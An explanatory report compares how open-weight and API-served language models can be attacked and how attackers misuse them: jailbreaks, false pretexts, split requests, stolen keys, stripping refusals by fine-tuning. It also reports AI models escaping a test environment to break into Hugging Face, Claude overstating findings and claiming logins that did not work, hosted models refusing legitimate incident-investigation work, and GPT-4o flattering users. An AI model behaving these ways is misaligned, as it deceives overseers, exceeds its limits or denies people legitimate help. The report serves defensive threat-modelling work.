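# Which attacker should safety training assume? Open-weight and API-served AI models compared

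## What is a threat model, and how does the way a model is released change it?

Large language models use billions of numerical parameters, called weights, to turn an input into text, code or actions on a computer. Developers release these models in two main ways. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and change. An API-served model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an application programming interface (API) that the provider controls. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are released this way.

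Before releasing a model, whether as open weights or through an API, developers usually train it to refuse requests for seriously harmful help. How well the refusals hold depends on who wants to get past them and what that person can do to the model. Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend.

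### Goal, knowledge, capability and budget

An attacker might want to break into a company's network and hope that a language model will do the skilled part of the work. Their goal is access to the network, and perhaps first an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to get in. Their knowledge includes what they know about hacking and what they have learned about the model's defences, such as that a filter reads every request. Their capability is what they can do to the model, which can range from only typing into a chat window to rewriting its weights. Their budget is the money, time and hardware they have.

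Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, similarly divide the attacker into objectives, access capabilities and knowledge. Budget should be listed separately because the price of an attack can determine whether a defence matters. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing, in one of several such experiments cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). That training would have been little obstacle to an attacker with a few hundred dollars and the right skills. The skills have become less of an obstacle too. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removing an open model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible within a few months of 2026. Hardware can still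 limit attackers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), on a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a 217 GB minimum and calls the hardware hurdle brutal, so an attacker with an ordinary laptop would have to rent bigger machines.

A request may not reveal the attacker's goal. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that Hugging Face first tried hosted Claude models for its investigation, but they refused much of the work because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. It turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests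 with a plainly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-development tasks without one. Refusals can therefore block an investigator and fail to stop an intruder who gives no reason for asking.

### Safety training and external safeguards

Safety training changes a model's weights. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters favour refusing requests for malware, the model learns to refuse them. External safeguards are separate from the weights. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user, and a provider can limit how fast an account sends requests or ban the account. CAISI calls the two kinds model-level and system-level safeguards.

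When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that its protections included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai held the weights back while it strengthened these protections. By 28 August, the weights were on Hugging Face, according to KIberblick. Screening and monitoring on Z.ai's servers don't cover copies run on other people's servers. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

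A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this can be very valuable, but that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable the filter. It protects a company that wants to prevent unwanted output from its customer-service bot, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs their own copy of the model.

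The effects of safety training remain in the downloaded weights, so a person who downloads GLM-5.3 and asks it outright for malware may well get a refusal. But that person can also tamper with the weights, either by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, or by abliteration, which removes the internal direction associated with refusal and needs no fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this onerous. Of the two protections, safety training is therefore the only one that an attacker must work to remove after downloading the model, and the amount of work can vary.

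### Four levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven ways of sharing a model, from keeping it fully private, as Google did with Flamingo, to publishing weights, data and code without restriction. The differences that matter most for a threat model fall into four levels.

| Level of access | What the attacker can do | What the provider sees | What the provider can do afterwards |
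|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send inputs, read outputs, try again | Requests and answers, and the account behind them | Patch the model or its filters, ban the account, withdraw the model |
| Query access with extra controls | All of that, and also adjust settings or write the opening of the answer | The same, including the settings | The same, and also switch the control off |
| Fine-tuning access | Train a hosted copy on their own data, then query it | The training data, and the copy's requests and answers | Reject the data, delete the copy, ban the account |
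| Weight access | Run, inspect, retrain and pass on the model | Downloads from the official page, and little else | Publish a better version, which nobody has to adopt |

An attacker with an ordinary account gets query access, which is enough to search for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safety training was meant to withhold. Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked. A provider can also withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered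 users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Programmers who use a model through an API often get controls that a chat window lacks. The important one here is prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefilling gives an attacker a second input to manipulate, besides the prompt, but the provider still runs every request and can remove the option for everyone at once.

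An attacker with fine-tuning access can change a model without ever seeing its weights. Li and colleagues describe this attacker as one who can only upload data to a training service and observe the results. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning interface, so *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper on testing open models with their safeguards removed, goes too far in treating changes to the weights as a threat only to open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues' experiment but adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The provider of a fine-tuning service can read the training data before using it, and it keeps the resulting model on its own machines.

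An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output), edit the model's internal activations, and retrain it. The developer receives no log of this and cannot take the release back. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o reversal with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could only have posted a corrected version. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated attacker will look for a copy elsewhere.

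The level of access to a model can change after its release. GLM-5.3 went from the first level to the fourth in two weeks. Theft could change access to a hosted model in the same way, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Why the levels nest, and where they stop nesting

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on a private server, send it ordinary requests, prefill its answers and fine-tune it. Weight holders can therefore use every attack available to someone who can only query the model, and their best attack succeeds at least as often. A model that withstands every attack by weight holders also withstands every query-only attack, but the reverse does not follow. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the model's refusals through prompts alone, so it calls the results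 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The access levels in the middle of the ladder don't follow a strict order, since a provider may sell fine-tuning but forbid prefilling. The argument also assumes that attackers face the same model. In practice, an attacker who can only send queries faces a hosted system, which is the model plus whatever the provider has built around it, while one who has the weights faces the model alone.

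Filters are the clearest difference. CAISI ran its safeguard tests on American models with their system-level protections on, as the public gets them. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, as someone hosting it at home would run it. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that results there might differ. The same weights can have quite different levels of protection depending on who hosts them, so a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail on the hosted one if a filter catches the answer.

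Hosted systems may also come with tools, such as web search or a place to run code, that someone running downloaded weights would have to supply. Legitimate users take on extra work too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running the model itself becomes responsible for access control, logging and monitoring. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested by the summer of 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. An attacker who picks the open-weight model gets complete control over a somewhat weaker assistant, and whether that is the better choice depends on the attacker's goal.

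Access to one model can also help an attacker find weaknesses in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes them harder to find directly. A developer who assumes that attackers have query access to its model has to allow for the possibility that they have already developed their attacks on a similar open-weight one.

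### Attack success rate

Researchers usually compare attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. An attack that gets harmful answers to 12 of 30 requests has a success rate of 40%. The rate depends as much on the attack as on the model.

SABRE was a defence for image-recognition models against norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes to an input whose mathematical size stays below a fixed limit. Its developers stated that the best attacks on a standard set of images succeeded just 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found a bug in the code that ran the attack. After he corrected one line, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against the same defence.

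The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters, because a model's resistance to a fixed list of attacks is little evidence that it will resist someone who can keep trying new ones. CAISI tested agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents a model reads. It took 31 public attacks and used the best of them for each model, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model, and plotted the success rate against the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

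A model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. When CAISI applied public jailbreaks to GLM-5.2, the answers often contained less relevant detail than they did without the jailbreaks. A grader who checks only whether the model complied would miss this.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The gap is wide enough to take seriously as evidence of what an attacker who can only query a model would face. We cannot tell from it how much of Claude's resistance lies in its weights, and how much would disappear if someone stole them.

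### The choice a developer faces

A developer has to choose which attacker to train against before knowing who will attack the model, and with an open-weight model, the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss. In August 2025, it published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, in which its researchers played an attacker with access to the weights and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This tested what a determined attacker might get out of the model, which is a separate question from whether training should prepare for that attacker.

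Safety training that assumes attackers can only query a model may offer little protection once outsiders can change its weights. Training a hosted model to resist retraining could make it less useful, and its customers cannot retrain it unless the provider sells fine-tuning or loses control of the weights. So which level of access should a given model's safety training assume?

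## Where did the norm-bounded attacker come from, and what does it leave out?

Much of the research on making models resist attack assumes an attacker who can change the numbers in an input, or the numbers inside the model, but only by a small amount. This attacker matches none of the four levels of access. The assumption comes from work on image recognition in the 2010s, and researchers later applied it to language models.

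### Small changes to images

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes a person would hardly notice could make a good classifier mislabel a picture. They picked a wrong label and searched by computer for the smallest change that would produce it. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label every picture in one set an ostrich. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

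On pictures of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hard for a person to read still left accuracy at 51%. The changes that the search found were about a sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker could therefore look for adversarial examples on one model and try them on another.

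The limit on the size of the change was based on the precision of digital images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that these images often store brightness in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer. A classifier has no good reason to treat two pictures differently if they differ by less than the file format can record. The paper therefore limited the largest change to any single pixel value, a measure called the max norm, to a small number ε.

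Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes work. A simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With enough values, the total can change a lot even though no single value has moved much. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple classifier to share the weakness. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the model's error would respond to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. It fooled one digit classifier 89.4% of the time. When they trained the same kind of network on such examples, the figure fell to 17.9%.

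### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker and the developer into one formula, which is still the standard statement of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. x is a picture and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, which has one number for each value in the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's weights. The "max" means the attacker picks the most damaging change in S. 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over pictures and labels drawn from D, the data the model has to handle. The "min" means the developer looks for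 the weights that make this average as small as possible. Everything the formula assumes about the attacker's capability is in S.

In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and let the attacker change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 levels out of 255. If a pixel's red value is 120, for example, the attacker can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. The training program starts at a random point in that range, say 123. It computes whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, finds that raising it would, and adds 2. A second such step brings the value to 127. A third would bring it to 129, which is outside the range, so the program sets it to 128.

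The program does this for every value in the photograph at once, repeating the process seven times to produce an altered photograph that the current model is more likely to misclassify. It then computes how each weight affects the loss on the altered photograph, with "cat" still as the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It must rerun the attack for the next batch of photographs because the model has changed. Each training step takes about eight rounds of gradient computation, compared with one in ordinary training.

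If the loss is small for every change in S, the set of permitted changes, none of those changes can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S. The trained model labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% when a stronger version of the attack altered them. Ordinary training gave this kind of network 95.2% on unaltered photographs, an early sign of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

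### What a limit of 8/255 permits

Image classifiers often work on colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. Most of the numbers can then take 17 different values, which allows up to 17^150,528 different pictures, a figure with more than 185,000 digits. Nearly all of them would look like the original to a person, perhaps with a little grain.

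If the simple classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one input number by 8/255 shifts the total by about 0.0003. An attacker who changes all 150,528 numbers by that amount, each in the right direction, can shift it by about 47.

The limit also rules out many changes that a person would barely notice. Turning a single black pixel white changes it by 255 levels, about 32 times the allowed change. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel breaks the limit along every sharp edge. The attacker also can't crop the picture or put a sticker on it.

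### Why text has no equivalent

The norm limit suits images because pixel brightness comes in fine, ordered steps, and changing it by a few steps doesn't turn a cat into something else. So a researcher can generate millions of altered pictures and know the right label for each without having people label them.

A norm bound doesn't work for text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is no token 3% of the way from "safe" to "unsafe". Limiting the number of changed words doesn't help either. A limit of one word would allow "This drug is safe for children" to become "This drug is unsafe for children", which reverses the meaning, but forbid "Kids can take this medicine without coming to harm", which means much the same as the original. Someone looking for a jailbreak also has no original prompt to stay close to, and can write anything,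 at any length, that gets them a useful answer.

Inside the model, though, text does become numbers. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, which its layers then turn into further lists called activations. A developer can add a small δ to these lists and measure its size, just as with pixels. The min-max formula stays mostly the same, but x becomes the embeddings, or the activations at some layer (as in latent adversarial training), and y becomes a refusal. The simulated attacker looks for the small δ that makes the model most likely to help with a harmful request. This is much easier than searching for words with the same effect, because the computer can follow the gradient directly.

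The idea of attacking a model's internal activations is as old as adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues improved a digit classifier by training it on altered layer outputs, and found that altering the higher layers seemed to help more than altering the input. Goodfellow and his co-authors found that some of their networks developed very large activations in response to such training, so a change of fixed size hardly mattered. People can judge how visible a pixel change of 8/255 is, but the same change to an activation could be large in one model and trivial in another.

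The norm-bounded attacker matches neither an API user nor someone who holds the weights. An API user sends text, and the provider's computers turn it into tokens and look up their embeddings. The user's words determine which rows of the embedding table the model reads, but the user can't alter a row or directly change a later layer. Someone who holds the weights can add any δ they like, but nothing keeps its size below ε, and they could fine-tune the refusals away instead. Training against the norm-bounded attacker may still help against real prompts if they push the activations in directions that the training covered, but the formula can't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

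Some hosted models accept pictures as well as text, and the user controls every pixel of those pictures. But a person with that much control can replace the whole picture, as Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) noted of cloud image services in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Security researchers were already objecting to the norm limit when it applied only to images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could detect. They found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind, and a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock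 it over.

Most of this argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, which Gilmer and colleagues call sketches, but they also ran an experiment. They tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the norm limit, on pictures in which they had altered only the background, leaving the digit readable. The classifier got none of them right. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused errors, typically within six tries and without access to the weights. Handwritten digits are a very simple test, but if robustness to small changes doesn't carry over to other changes there, it would be rash to assume that it does in harder cases.

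Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view from inside a company, where they had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's input and don't have to keep their changes small. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so a more robust model would not have fixed them.

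*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on what attackers did. The researchers obtained a month of records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied how each one worked. The tricks were simple, and phishers have used some of them for decades. Of the 100 pages, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the company's name.

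Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain whether real attackers compute gradients, since a page made with gradients and one made by guesswork may look alike. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything else.

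They also describe Facebook's defences against spam, where an attacker has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a model judges the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them, so it is hard to learn from repeated attempts. Most research doesn't test anything like this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, 63% used images and only 20% experimented on real systems.

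Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it needs, which Apruzzese and colleagues also found misleading. In a contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning pair needed 320 queries and finished on day 42, while one person working alone needed 608 but finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time watching their rivals, so the difference in work was smaller than the difference in dates, but a query count leaves out human effort entirely.

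For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners about who could reach their models and data, then compared the answers with what six well-known kinds of attack require. All six were possible against at least some of the practitioners' systems, but research tended to assume that attackers had more access than they did in practice, such as far more queries than companies allowed. The survey also asked whether participants had encountered an attack, but the comparison is based on access, so it shows which attacks are possible, not how common they are. The finding about queries also applies better to a company's internal model than to a chatbot that anyone can message all day.

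Whether a defence is worth having also depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) estimate this with a simple calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that attacks always fool an ordinary model but don't lower a robust model's accuracy, and that every error costs the same. If the ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of inputs are attacks, and making the model robust lowers its accuracy by z, the two models break even when z = A × p. For an ordinary model that is 95% accurate, with 1% of inputs being attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build a robust model, especially as robust training costs much more.

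That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary error, which they call unrealistic. If an attack is 100 times as harmful, the same calculation favors the robust model as long as its accuracy stays above about 47%. Equal harm may be roughly right for a spam filter, but it is clearly wrong for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Their assumption that a robust model defeats every attack is also too optimistic, given the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reported.

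### What the norm limit is good for

Goodfellow, who helped introduce the norm limit in 2014, also co-wrote the 2018 critique. According to that critique, he and his earlier co-authors had meant the limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the solutions had not carried over. Goodfellow still disagreed with some of his fellow critics, arguing that research on small changes can teach us basic things about neural networks, and that for security, how easily an attacker can find a model's errors matters more than how many it makes. For example, the fast gradient sign method tries only one point within the limit, and on most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error.

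Testing with a norm limit can also expose a bad defence with little effort. An attacker who can make any change to a picture can make a small one, so a defence that fails against small changes will also fail against someone with the same knowledge and more freedom. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence works, as the altered backgrounds showed.

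This reasoning works less well for language models. Someone who controls a picture can make small changes to it, but an API user can't directly change a model's embeddings. A hosted model could fail badly against changes to its embeddings and still refuse every harmful prompt that anyone manages to write. If the attacker has the weights, the original argument holds, and failing the test is a bad sign.

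Network intrusion detectors, which watch a company's traffic for break-ins, pose the same problem. Outsiders can't query them or see their outputs. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) concludes that attacks on these detectors remain largely impractical. It also finds that regular retraining on fresh data can weaken gradient attacks, even without adversarial training. Yet in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers use gradient attacks to compare about 2,200 detector designs. They call the attacker in these tests highly unrealistic but chose it deliberately, reasoning that a design that withstands it should do even better against weaker attackers.

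### When gradients did matter

Computing gradients helped researchers evade Gmail's malware scanner. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could therefore compute gradients on their own copy to find changes that would make Magika misidentify a file's type. By changing just 13 bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They also showed that such a file could get past Gmail's whole malware check.

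The method they adapted came from research on language models, where Zou and colleagues had developed it to find text that changes a model's response when added to a prompt. It uses gradients to suggest which tokens to swap, then tries the actual swaps. The result is ordinary text, which can be sent to a model without access to its embeddings.

The small number of changed bytes showed how weak Magika was, but the attacker had no need to keep it small. Malware can still work after 1,000 bytes are changed, and nobody inspects the file by eye as they might a photograph. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still use the count to gauge how difficult an attack is and to compare defences. Google has since deployed a defended version that a well-resourced attacker, allowed to change 50 bytes, fools only 20% of the time.

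The researchers had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves, so this isn't an example of a criminal using gradients. But anyone could have downloaded the same model. Users could only send files to Gmail, and the published weights let them plan those files in advance.

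## What do people who misuse AI models actually do?

The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied relied on blurred logos and cropped pictures. People who misuse language models also favour simple methods. In most of the attacks that AI companies and security firms described in detail in 2025 and 2026, the attacker sent requests to a model without changing its weights. Others do depend on changed weights, either downloading models whose refusals someone else has removed or fine-tuning models for their own purposes.

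| How the person got help | Example | Access to the model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pretext or jailbreak | A two-week attack on a European telecom | Query access was enough | The attacker left a directory open online |
| Work split into harmless-looking parts | Spyware aimed at people in Iran | Query access, through free accounts | The provider investigated |
| Stolen or resold accounts | A month of attacks on European political parties and media | Query access in someone else's name | The provider investigated |
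| Download of a model without refusals | More than 6,500 such models on one platform | Weight access, though many users only run the model | Public listings |
| Custom fine-tuning | 5,000 image models of real people | Weight access, with retraining | Public listings |

### False pretexts and jailbreaks

Companies hire testers to break into their networks, and a language model can't check whether a user has been hired to do this. In July 2026, the security company Deepwatch described a case in which attackers posed as authorised testers, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then ran commands for them. Deepwatch took the details from other people's reports.

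People use false pretexts outside hacking too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user in China who claimed to work for a manufacturer in the American defence sector. The user had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thinks the real customer was the Chinese navy.

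Users often reword a request after a model refuses it. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a radio station that broadcast pro-Russian propaganda, and had Claude score the staff's articles partly on political grounds. When Claude objected to the political part, the user gave that part a neutral name and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the user began attributing such claims to anonymous sources.

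Other attackers rely on a jailbreak. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Malbear Labs uncovered. The attacker built an agent, a program that lets a model carry out a long task step by step. It ran on a model called DeepSeek Flash, with a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters. For more than two weeks, the agent attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud. The attacker occasionally sent it messages, some as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts.

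The agent reported that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had checked this with any victim. Such reports need checking. In a 2025 case, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work.

By the time Malbear published its findings, anyone could download a version of DeepSeek's Flash model without refusals. Someone running that version would hardly have needed such a long jailbreak, so this attacker was probably using the model as DeepSeek had trained it. Mascellino's article doesn't say whose computers the model ran on.

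### Work split into harmless-looking parts

An Iranian user with free Claude accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations, built spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. The spyware could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy passwords from Chrome. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less well when the user split the projects into requests that each looked like ordinary web development and continued the work in later, smaller sessions.

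A weapons team in northern Yemen also spread its work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed its purpose. The team used several copies of Claude Code at once to produce guidance software for rockets and missiles. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

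Some misuse hardly needs to be split into smaller requests to avoid detection. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude draft supplier enquiries and tender documents for goods that European trade controls barred Russians from buying. Anthropic calls this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane on its own.

Safety training can't do much about a request that contains nothing harmful. A model that refused to build the Iranian user's web pages would also have to refuse many honest web developers. The evidence of harm is in the pattern across sessions. A provider can look for that pattern in its records, but nobody can when a person runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

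### Stolen and resold access

Providers ban accounts for misuse, which gives attackers a reason to use other people's accounts. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks, entirely on stolen API keys, the codes providers use to recognise paying customers. The hacktivist wrote a scanner to find keys that customers had accidentally exposed, and switched between them so that the malicious requests mixed with the owners' own.

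According to Anthropic, the hacktivist had 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them. This person took about 140,000 records, some of them containing people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. They also built a dark-web service where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

Someone with a stolen key can run attacks at another person's expense and under their name, or sell the key. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves now routinely look for such keys. In *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, Cimpanu (2026) reports that an attacker took more than 50,000 keys, tokens and other secrets from over 400 organisations, and searched for logins for AI services, among other things.

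Resellers have made a business of this. They open accounts under false identities or buy stolen keys, replace each key when its allowance runs out, and pass their customers' requests on to the model. Some also cheat their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

Other resellers deliver what they promise. Anthropic found more than a dozen unrelated customers using one reseller's account, and they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does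 not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attacks' low cost to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers can therefore get cheap access to a model through a reseller, without handling its weights. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

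Stolen and resold accounts give only query access, so they don't change what an attacker can do to the model, but they make the provider's enforcement less effective. If the provider disables a stolen key, it cuts off the rightful owner too, and the thief moves to the next key. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind one reseller platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days.

### Moving to a more permissive model

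That platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic noticed it when a biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and escapes the immune system. The platform's operator had already arranged for a competitor's model to take requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the operator routed biology questions to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator described to it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

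A researcher working on avian influenza sent thousands of messages to Claude, all of them to the weaker models Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The protection came from external filters, which blocked such high-risk work on Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards, but it fits what is known about how little the older models could do in biology.

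Hackers compare models too. In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described an attacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who had set up Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and several Chinese models, but did most of the automated hacking with DeepSeek, through its maker's own API. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

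Unit 42 infers that controls at the Western companies probably steered the attacker towards DeepSeek. That may well be true, but convenience could also explain the choice, since the attacker used a proxy service to reach the Western tools and could connect to DeepSeek directly. The automated attacks didn't break into anything. The attacker's confirmed successes, including stealing data from three organisations, came from manual hacking.

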